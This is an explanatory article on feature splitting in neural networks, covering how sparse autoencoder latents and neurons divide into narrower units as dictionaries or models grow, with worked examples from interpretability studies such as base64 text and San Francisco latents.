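# Feature splitting: how broad features divide into narrower ones as networks and dictionaries grow

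## What is a feature, and what does it mean for one to split?

Feature splitting occurs when researchers find one broad unit in a neural network at a small scale of analysis, and several narrower units in its place at a larger scale. For example, a single unit that responds to every punctuation mark may be replaced by separate units for commas, periods and question marks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in its study of a small language model at the AI company Anthropic. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by breaking it into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Splitting is a problem for this approach because, if the list of parts changes whenever the analysis gets finer, it is not obvious that any one list is right.

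### Activations, features and directions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has a list of numbers, called its activations. Most of the mathematics below relies on treating this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so a token's activations there form a vector in 512 dimensions.

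A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those numbers, such as the text being in French, the token being a comma, or the name belonging to an athlete. The field has no agreed definition more precise than that. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use the word for an interpretable property that most people would recognise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and had doubts about all of them. If any function of the input counted, a mixture such as "cat plus car" would be as much a feature as "cat". Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude any that a network has learned but nobody understands yet, such as a chemical regularity in a protein-folding model. They used the third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently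 large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. It is also awkward for describing feature splitting, because it leaves open whether "punctuation mark" is a feature if a large enough network has separate neurons for commas and periods.

How does a list of numbers represent a property? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis: each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is roughly a sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In symbols,

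$$h(x) \approx \rho_1(x)\,w_1 + \rho_2(x)\,w_2 + \dots$$

where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, ρ₁(x) is the strength of feature 1 on that input, and w₁ is the direction of feature 1. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty each had a direction. Only the last step, from features to activations, has to be linear. Working out whether a passage is in French can be as complicated as it likes.

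Some representations may not correspond to a single direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes evidence that models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which no single direction can capture. It adds that this interpretation is contested, because correlated one-direction features compressed into a layer could also produce a circle.

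### Superposition

Some features have their own neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, a reading along any overlapping direction picks up a little of it.

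Shi and colleagues give a small example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, reading along its own direction gives t and reading along each of the other two gives −t/2. Replacing negative numbers with zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three features are active at equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few occur together.

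However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles in a two-neuron layer. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, the task is to find the directions. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large list. The list is the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. In its basic form the autoencoder has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

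$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the activation vector, with n numbers, and m is the number of latents. The encoder multiplies x by the m-by-n matrix W_enc and adds the m numbers in b_enc. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The result, f, is a list of m numbers, one activation for each latent, and most of them are zero. The decoder multiplies f by the n-by-m matrix W_dec and adds a constant vector b_dec, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires.

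Training adjusts the matrices and the constants to make a loss small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ in each position. The term ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, and it penalises solutions that use many latents or use them strongly. The number λ weights this penalty against the reconstruction error, so raising it gives sparser activity and a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length one, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making activity sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

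Dictionary width, m, is the number of latents. The researcher chooses it before training, and it limits how many different directions the autoencoder can use. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. In the standard version, λ controls L0 only indirectly. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose L0 directly.

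An invented example shows the arithmetic. A layer has three neurons, its dictionary has four latents, and both constants are zero. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation and each latent's decoder direction, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. The token is a comma in a line of dialogue, and its activation is x = (2, 3.08, 3.94).

| Latent | Decoder direction | Dot product with x | Activation after ReLU |
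|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation mark | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Dialogue | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| Korean text | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| HTTP request | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.304 | 0 |

Two latents are active, so L0 on this input is 2. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4). It differs from x by 0.08 in one position and 0.06 in another, for a squared error of 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01. The activations sum to 7, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.07 and the total loss is 0.08.

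This loss has no term for whether a latent is meaningful. Gao and colleagues consider an infinitely wide autoencoder that is allowed to use only one latent per input. It could place a latent at every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly, but a researcher would learn nothing from it about how the activations are organised. A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature, and showing that the network represents the same thing takes further evidence. (Many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both the latent and what the network represents.) The width of a dictionary also does not give the number of features in the network. Shi and colleagues repeat a warning from the makers of one large public collection of autoencoders that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

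### What it means for a latent to split

Feature splitting usually means that one latent in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary corresponds to two or more in a larger dictionary. Suppose a researcher trains a narrow and a wide sparse autoencoder on the same activations. The narrow one has a latent that fires on punctuation marks. The wide one instead has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, which together fire on about the same tokens. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. In Bricken and colleagues' original case, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, split into three.

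The word "splitting" is a little misleading because no latent divides during training. The two dictionaries are trained separately, and the researcher matches their latents afterwards.

The broad direction remains in the wide dictionary, where Bussmann and colleagues describe it as implicit in the decoder vector of each narrow latent. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so the comma latent has to supply the "punctuation mark" part of the activation as well as the part specific to commas. In the invented dictionary above, a comma latent's decoder direction would lean partly towards (1, 0, 0). The reconstruction is no worse as a result, but a person who searches the wide dictionary for a punctuation latent will not find one, even if the network uses the general property.

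Some new latents in a wide dictionary do not come from splits. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries also contain latents for information that smaller ones did not capture at all. A split can also be incomplete, so that the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Researchers call this feature absorption.

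Papers on feature splitting often refer to hierarchies of features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines two features as a hierarchy if one, the parent, is present whenever the other, the child, is. "Punctuation mark" is the parent of "comma" because every comma is a punctuation mark. The reverse doesn't hold, since many punctuation marks are not commas. "Blue" and "square" don't form a hierarchy, because blue things come in every shape and squares in every colour. A latent that fires only on blue squares has merged these two separable features, which is called composition.

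### Two meanings of scale

Researchers speak of splitting "with scale" in two quite different situations.

In one kind of splitting, the network itself is larger. Gurnee and colleagues compared seven language models from the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). As an illustration, they suggest that a small model might have a single neuron for words in all capitals, while a larger model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. This is called neuron splitting, and it doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

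In the other situation, the network stays the same and only the dictionary grows. Most of the evidence on splitting is of this kind. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. Leask and colleagues did the same for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

Splitting in a dictionary does not establish whether features split in the network. When a wider dictionary has separate latents for commas and periods, the network's weights are still the same. The finer latents may correspond to a distinction that the network already represented but the narrower dictionary was too small to express. They may also be a by-product of the sparsity penalty, in which case they provide little evidence about how the network organises punctuation.

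The inference fails in the other direction too. A larger network has different weights and activations. If it has separate neurons for separate kinds of capitalised word, that is evidence about what networks represent when they have enough capacity. A wider dictionary on the small network might still not find the same division, because the small network may not represent it.

Splitting is even harder to interpret when the network and the dictionary both change size. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. A dictionary of fixed width therefore probably captures less detail in a large network than in a small one, and this alone could make a feature look less divided in the large network.

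### Probes, scores and angles

Later evidence relies on a few standard measurements. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a labelled property of the input, such as whether a token is a punctuation mark. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons or latents. If a probe does well with k = 1, a single unit carries most of the information about the property. If it does well only with k = 5, the information is spread over several units.

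Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases that it identifies. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

If a text contains 40 commas, 45 periods and 15 question marks, a perfect comma latent detects 40 of the 100 punctuation marks. It never fires wrongly, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.57. A probe with k = 2 that adds a perfect period latent has a recall of 0.85 and an F1 score of 0.92.

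A unit narrower than the property should have high precision and low recall, as Gurnee and colleagues note. Low precision with high recall suggests a broader unit or a polysemantic one. These readings need some care with sparse autoencoders, because the autoencoder's settings also affect precision and recall. Chanin and colleagues looked for latents that track a word's first letter in Google's Gemma 2 2B. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0.

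The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the invented dictionary, the dialogue and HTTP latents have a cosine similarity of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar meanings have small angles between their decoder directions, even across dictionaries of different widths. A high cosine similarity is therefore a common first clue to which narrow latents have replaced which broad one.

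## Do features split when the network itself gets larger?

Researchers noticed splitting in networks before they noticed it in dictionaries. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) looked at neurons in language models of different sizes and saw several cases where one neuron in a small model seemed to become several in a larger one. One small model had a neuron for hexadecimal text, which writes numbers with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. A larger model had neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Another small-model neuron responded to words that exist in English but were being used as German, such as "die", and the larger model had a separate neuron for each of these words.

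They mention these cases briefly, among patterns that they did not investigate in detail. The models were also unusual. Most neurons in an ordinary language model are hard to interpret, so Elhage and colleagues changed the function that each layer applies to its neurons, to encourage features to line up with single neurons. The new function is

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

where softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to one. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. In models of up to 40 layers, human evaluators found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, against about 35% with the usual function.

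The evidence for these splits is limited in two ways. The evaluators judged neurons by the passages that activated them most strongly, and Elhage and colleagues later warned that such passages provide little information about weaker activations. A neuron that looks specific to "3" might also respond weakly to other hexadecimal characters. The models also rescaled each layer's output after applying the new function, and there were signs that this allowed small activations across many neurons to still represent features. A larger model with no hexadecimal neuron could therefore still represent hexadecimal text in general, along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

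### Probing seven models of different sizes

A year later, Gurnee and colleagues made a more systematic comparison using seven Pythia models. The smallest has 70 million parameters, 6 layers and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters, 32 layers and 524,288 neurons. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order for the same number of steps, so differences between them don't come from the data.

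The researchers labelled text for more than 100 yes-or-no features, grouped into ten collections. The collections included parts of speech, the programming language of a source file, the natural language of parliamentary proceedings, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people, such as their occupation. For each feature, model and layer, they trained a probe that could use 256 neurons. They then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained the probe, until it used only one neuron. They took the best layer's F1 score on held-out text and averaged the scores within each collection.

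As models grow, the one-neuron score should rise if a feature moves onto a dedicated neuron and fall if a broad neuron splits. After a split, the score for several neurons should stay high.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature. The drop was clear for programming languages and facts about people, but the number barely changed for parts of speech and compound words, which surprised the researchers. Plain-text features cover properties such as whether a token is all capitals, contains a digit or starts with a space. For some of the simplest of these, the smallest models seemed to need fewer neurons than the larger ones.

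Only the plain-text result suggests splitting. Gurnee and colleagues propose an explanation for this kind of result, with the example of an all-capitals neuron that divides, but they did not identify the narrower neurons in a large model or trace them to a broader one in a small model.

The all-capitals feature could also look spread out without having split, because the network has little need for a dedicated neuron. Whether a token is all capitals depends on the token alone, so the information is already in its embedding, the vector with which the token enters the network. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is why probes found no dedicated neurons for prefixes and suffixes. The same could be true of capitals, especially in larger models, whose embeddings have up to 4,096 numbers, compared with 512 in the smallest.

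A low score for one neuron and a high score for several can have causes other than splitting. Superposition produces this pattern because several polysemantic neurons can jointly pick out a feature that none of them picks out alone. Composition also produces it, as when a network recognises a living female soccer player from three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. None of these is a narrower version of the combined feature. To tell a split from superposition, Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons fire together. If "athlete" has split into types of athlete, only one of the narrower neurons should fire on each name.

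Even then, the neurons may be less narrow than they seem. Some appeared to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete, but when the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, most turned out to respond to anything about a sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. A neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model is a better candidate for a fragment of a broader feature. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or some past participles. Its precision for verbs is high and its recall is low, as one would expect after a split. But there is no matching observation of a broader verb neuron in a smaller model, and a network could learn this odd category without ever having had a general one.

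### Removing the French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that respond to French text. To test how much the models depend on them, they set one such neuron to zero on every token and measured the increase in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

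Splitting could explain the difference. If the larger model has separate neurons for French nouns, French verbs and so on, removing one leaves the rest in place. But redundancy would have the same effect, if several neurons each detect French text in general and the others make up for the loss of one. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility for neurons that respond to a person's gender, occupation or being alive, because removing one barely affected the model's answers about people. They suggest that other neurons might provide a backup, or that the network might have computed the fact earlier, with the neuron only reflecting the result.

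Each neuron may also simply matter less in a bigger network. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smaller one, and removing one had 40 times less effect. The close match could be a coincidence, but some drop would be unsurprising even if nothing had split or been copied.

The way the researchers measured their language and code neurons counts against splitting. They recorded each neuron's activation on every token, so that they wouldn't mistake a neuron that responds only to French nouns for one that responds to French in general. If the neuron in the largest model still fires throughout French text, it is a broad neuron, and splitting has not replaced it. A more informative experiment would remove neurons individually and in groups, then check which tokens the model predicts less well. After a split, removing a French-noun neuron should worsen predictions mostly around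 nouns. If the neurons are instead redundant, removing any one should have little effect on any token, but removing them all should have a large effect.

### Finer features or rarer ones?

Gurnee and colleagues explain their mixed results with both splitting and the quantization model of scaling, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under the quantization model, as Gurnee and colleagues summarize it, features have a natural order, set by how much each one reduces a network's loss. Small networks learn the most useful features, and larger networks also learn features that are useful less often. This would explain why parts of speech look the same at every size, since even the smallest model has learned them, and why some facts about people get their own neurons only in larger models. It also fits the idea that larger networks learn a growing part of one shared set of features.

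The quantization model and splitting both predict more narrow features in a larger network. They differ on what happens to the broad ones. If the network only adds rarer features, a neuron for all capitals should survive alongside a new neuron for Python constants. If the broad neuron splits, it should disappear, or at least stop covering some of its old cases. Redundancy leads to a different pattern again:

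| As the network grows | Best single neuron for the broad property | Several neurons together | Effect of removing the best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network adds rarer features | Still a good match | Little better than one | About the same |
| The broad neuron splits | High precision, falling recall | Still a good match | Harm on one part of the cases |
| The network adds copies of the broad neuron | Still a good match | Little better than one | Little harm anywhere |

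These patterns are idealised. In every row, a neuron's effect may shrink as the network grows, as the French example suggests, so it is more informative to look at which cases are harmed than at the total damage.

The same new neuron can also count as evidence for either process, depending on which label the researcher tests. If a larger model gains a neuron for Python constants, a probe for Python constants improves, which looks like the model adding a rarer feature. But a probe for all capitals gets worse if the old broad neuron has gone, which looks like splitting. Both descriptions could be right, since a network might learn the narrow features because they are useful, and the broad neuron might then become redundant. The hexadecimal cases don't settle the question, because the neuron for "3" could be a fragment of the old hexadecimal neuron or an addition to a general representation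 that the observers did not see.

Fixed labels also make splitting easy to miss. If "French" divides into parts that nobody has labeled, the probe for French needs more neurons, but researchers can't tell from this what the parts are. Gurnee and colleagues warn that labels suited to a small model may suit a larger one less well if it uses more specific features.

### Dictionaries trained on networks of different sizes

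Sparse autoencoders avoid the need for labels, and two studies from 2026 trained them on models of several sizes. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, used a single dictionary for many layers of a model. For each token, their method picks the layer whose activation has the strongest estimated effect on the model's prediction, and the autoencoder learns from that layer. They applied it to two model families, Llama and Qwen:

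| Model | Dictionary width | Active latents per token | Latents counted as interpretable | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more parts for the method to find. That may be true, but the table doesn't isolate model size, because dictionary width and the number of active latents grow with it and the models come from two families. Width alone does not explain the increase, since the share of latents that pass the test also rises, from 6% to over 40%. However, the test itself may favour larger models. The test counts a latent as interpretable if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts, and the method rescales activation vectors to a length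 of about 30 in the smallest model and 64 in the largest. The fixed threshold is therefore probably harder to reach in the smallest model, although the different numbers of active latents complicate the comparison.

The count also depends heavily on the method. On the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary TopK autoencoder trained on one layer gave 2,916 interpretable latents, compared with ScopeSAE's 5,319. Zeng and colleagues also did not match latents across models, so the extra latents in the 8-billion-parameter model could be pieces of broader ones in the smaller models, or they could represent features that the smaller models lack.

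Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the dictionary the same size. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents, about 20 of them newly active on each token, on ten models: seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, two Gemma 2 models and one Llama model. Their autoencoders carry some of each latent's activation forward from one token to the next:

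$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Here a is the new activation of latent j at token t, and h is the running value that the decoder uses. λ is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each latent, that determines how quickly the old value fades. (It is unrelated to the λ that weights the sparsity penalty in a standard autoencoder.) With λ = 0.125, an eighth of the running value remains after one token and less than 2% after two.

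The median λ rose from 0.125 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.338 in the largest. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between size and median λ was 0.927, where 1 would mean that median λ rose with every increase in size. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more capacity to track long contexts, but leave testing this explanation to later work. Even in the largest model, a latent with the median λ keeps only about 4% of its running value after three tokens.

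This result does not show splitting either, because it concerns how long latents stay active, and the researchers did not match latents between models. Every dictionary also had 16,384 latents, which probably describe a 12-billion-parameter model more coarsely than a small one, as Gao and colleagues' results suggest. Coarser latents might stay active for longer, since a latent for French text is useful over more tokens than one for French verbs. If so, λ rises partly because the dictionary is too narrow for the larger networks.

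### What a controlled test would need

A direct test of splitting would start with networks of several sizes trained on the same data, as the Pythia models are. It would include several networks of each size that differ only in their random starting weights. Networks of the same size will not divide up their inputs in exactly the same way, and without repeats a researcher could mistake this variation for an effect of size.

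The next step is to match features across networks, which a researcher can do by running the networks on the same text and comparing the tokens on which their neurons or latents fire. Comparing decoder directions doesn't work when the networks have different widths, because cosine similarity is undefined between a vector of 512 numbers and one of 4,096. Even at equal widths, the axes of two separately trained networks need not correspond. Gurnee and colleagues propose a version of this token-based matching for neurons, in which a probe predicts a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower ones.

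Suppose a neuron in a small network fires on 1,000 hexadecimal tokens. In a large network, three neurons fire on 400, 350 and 200 of those tokens, with no overlap, and on nothing else. Together they cover 95% of the original neuron's tokens, while the best single match has an F1 score of only 0.57. This looks like a split, but network size doesn't explain it if a second small network shows the same three-way division. The researcher should also count how often a broad neuron in the large network corresponds to several narrow ones in the small network. If features split as networks grow, this should happen less often than the reverse.

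Testing this for latents requires dictionaries of several widths on each network, with several random seeds at each width. The networks should be compared at the same dictionary width, at widths proportional to network size, and at widths that give equal reconstruction error. If a wide dictionary on the small network splits a feature the same way as a dictionary on the large one, the small network already represented the finer distinction. If the split appears only in the large network, over a wide range of dictionary widths and in most runs, that would be much better evidence that the network itself has changed.

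A shared dictionary could make it easier to match latents across networks. A crosscoder uses one list of latents for several layers and gives each layer its own encoder and decoder. A researcher could instead give each network its own encoder and decoder, so that every latent has a counterpart in the other networks. The sparsity rule could still favour narrow latents, so researchers would also need to vary the dictionary's width.

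The researcher would still need to check whether the broad feature has gone. They could train a probe on hexadecimal text that uses only some of the characters, then test it on the others. If the large network still has a general direction for hexadecimal text, the probe should recognise the characters it wasn't trained on. If only separate features for each character remain, it should do much worse on them. A probe trained on all the characters, with access to every neuron, could succeed even in the second case by adding up the narrow neurons.

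## What happens when a larger dictionary is trained on the same network?

Splits are easier to trace when only the dictionary grows, because researchers can compare latents by their decoder directions as well as by the tokens they fire on. Bricken and colleagues did this with dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. Their network was a one-layer version of the transformer, the standard design for language models. They used the same sparsity penalty weight for all three dictionaries.

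### How base64 text divides

The smallest dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The middle dictionary has three, which together fire on about the same tokens, and the largest has many more.

Bricken and colleagues had studied one of the three latents in detail and noticed that it did not fire on some base64 text, so they examined the other two. One of the three fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent does so much less for tokens made of digits.

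The exception probably comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It keeps neighbouring digits together, so it cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". A token of digits is therefore never followed by another, even in a completely random string. A network that distinguishes digits from letters can use this pattern to make better predictions, although the pattern is not a property of base64 itself.

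The remaining latent had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Base64 turns every three characters of ordinary text into four, so the researchers took strings from each latent's strongest examples and decoded them in groups of four. This latent's strings decoded to text with stretches of readable ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation, while none of the strongest examples for the letter and digit latents did. Encoded text is presumably easier to predict than encoded images or random data, because the patterns of the original text carry over.

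The kinds of base64 these three latents respond to can overlap. Whether a token consists of letters or digits depends only on the token, while whether it encodes readable text depends on the string around it. A token can be made of letters and also encode text. The evidence about readable text comes only from each latent's strongest examples, so the latents may overlap more at weaker activations.

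### Splitting and merging in technical prose

In the smallest dictionary, three latents respond to tokens in different kinds of technical writing. Bricken and colleagues traced them into the larger dictionaries by linking latents with sufficiently similar activations, with a cut-off chosen partly to keep their diagram readable. The larger dictionaries distinguish "the" from "a", which come before slightly different sets of nouns. They also distinguish subjects such as machine learning and abstract algebra.

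Some narrow latents descend from several broad ones, so latents merge as well as split, and the links between them do not form a tree. This is expected when a narrow latent combines properties that different broad latents represent. A latent for "the" in physics papers, for example, could activate on cases previously covered by a latent for "the" in technical prose and by another for physics in general. Some links may depend on the cut-off, but the larger dictionaries generally have more specific latents.

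The narrower latents also affect the network's predictions differently. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is approximately linear. Multiplying its decoder direction by the weights between the layer and the output gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, which measures how much the latent raises or lowers that token's probability. Some of the tokens with high scores are:

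| Latent | Dictionary width | Words that it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| "The" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| "The" in machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The network seems to use these finer distinctions, and the next words each latent favours are better evidence of this than its activations alone. The autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations and receives no information about which words come next, so if its finer divisions were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect the machine-learning latent to favour "classifier". But the network may not treat "the in machine learning" as a single unit. It could have one direction for "the" in technical prose and another for machine learning, and their sum would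 favour much the same words.

### One token in many contexts

Small dictionaries also contain many latents that each fire on every instance of one token and on nothing else. One fires on " P", a capital P with a space before it, which is how the tokenizer starts words such as "Pattern". Bricken and colleagues found this strange at first, because a network can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without using this layer, so using the layer's neurons to represent " P" seemed unnecessary.

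They think the network has many features for " P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the next token, rather than one general " P" feature. A small dictionary represents them all with a single latent, which a larger dictionary replaces with what they call a "zoo" of narrower ones. They found these by looking through the dictionary by hand, so this example depends more on their judgement than the mathematics example does.

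If they are right, the small dictionary is the misleading one here, because its broad latent combines features that are separate in the network. The base64 latent responds to a context and divides partly by token, while the " P" latent responds to a token and divides by context. In both cases the larger dictionary has latents for particular tokens in particular contexts, which is a common pattern in this model.

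### San Francisco and the earthquakes

A one-layer model contains very little information about the world. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through the network. Each dictionary averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, and its reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

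Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The approximate numbers of live latents below follow from the widths and the shares of dead latents:

| Dictionary width | Share of dead latents | Live latents | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
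| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The smallest dictionary has one San Francisco latent. The middle dictionary has two in its place, and the largest has eleven, all with decoder directions close to the original's. Near its Golden Gate Bridge latent, the largest dictionary also has latents for particular places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio.

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. The number of San Francisco latents also grows about 11-fold. With only one example, this match could easily be a coincidence, but it shows why nominal width can exaggerate how much finer a dictionary is.

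In the same part of the dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents at the two larger sizes. Even the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seem unrelated to earthquakes. The earthquake latents are therefore new coverage, meaning that they represent something no latent in the smallest dictionary did.

Covering new concepts and splitting existing features both make a dictionary more detailed, so the number of extra latents isn't enough to determine how many features have split. Bussmann and colleagues cite an estimate that when a dictionary doubles in width, about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts, and the rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller one, but more sparsely. By that estimate, going from 1,000 latents to 2,000 would give about 670 latents for new concepts and about 1,330 for concepts similar to the original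 ones.

### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Templeton and colleagues also studied which concepts get their own latents. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not.

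The threshold was similar across the categories and depended on the number of live latents. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below

$$f \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

where f is the share of tokens that mention the concept and N_live is the number of live latents. For the smallest dictionary this is roughly one mention per million tokens, and for the largest it is one per 12 million. A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have a latent only in the largest dictionary. One that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

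The threshold is gradual, so some concepts below it have latents and some above it do not. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the results for all three dictionaries fell close to one S-shaped curve. The frequencies are rough, because counting a name such as "lead" includes the word's other meanings.

A simple reason for the rule is that an error on a rare concept adds little to the average loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds (2025)* develops a theory along these lines, in which the autoencoder divides a limited number of latents among features and each feature's error is weighted by its frequency. However, it isn't clear whether the frequency that matters is the one in the autoencoder's training data or the one in the network's. Claude 3 Sonnet and the autoencoders were trained on similar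 mixtures of text, so a rare concept might lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the autoencoder's training data, or because the network itself represents it weakly.

The London boroughs are evidence that a concept can lack a latent because of the dictionary rather than the network. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of them. For each concept, they gave the network a short phrase, took the five most active latents on the last token and had the model describe what each one fires on. A human then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. This procedure would miss a borough whose latent ranked below the top five or was poorly described, so the true coverage could be somewhat higher.

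A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. The frequency rule predicts roughly when a new latent will appear, whether or not it comes from a split. A latent for one London borough might take over cases from a general London latent, or it might capture information that the smaller dictionary missed. The rule does not predict whether the general latent will disappear.

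### Counts from other models and kinds of data

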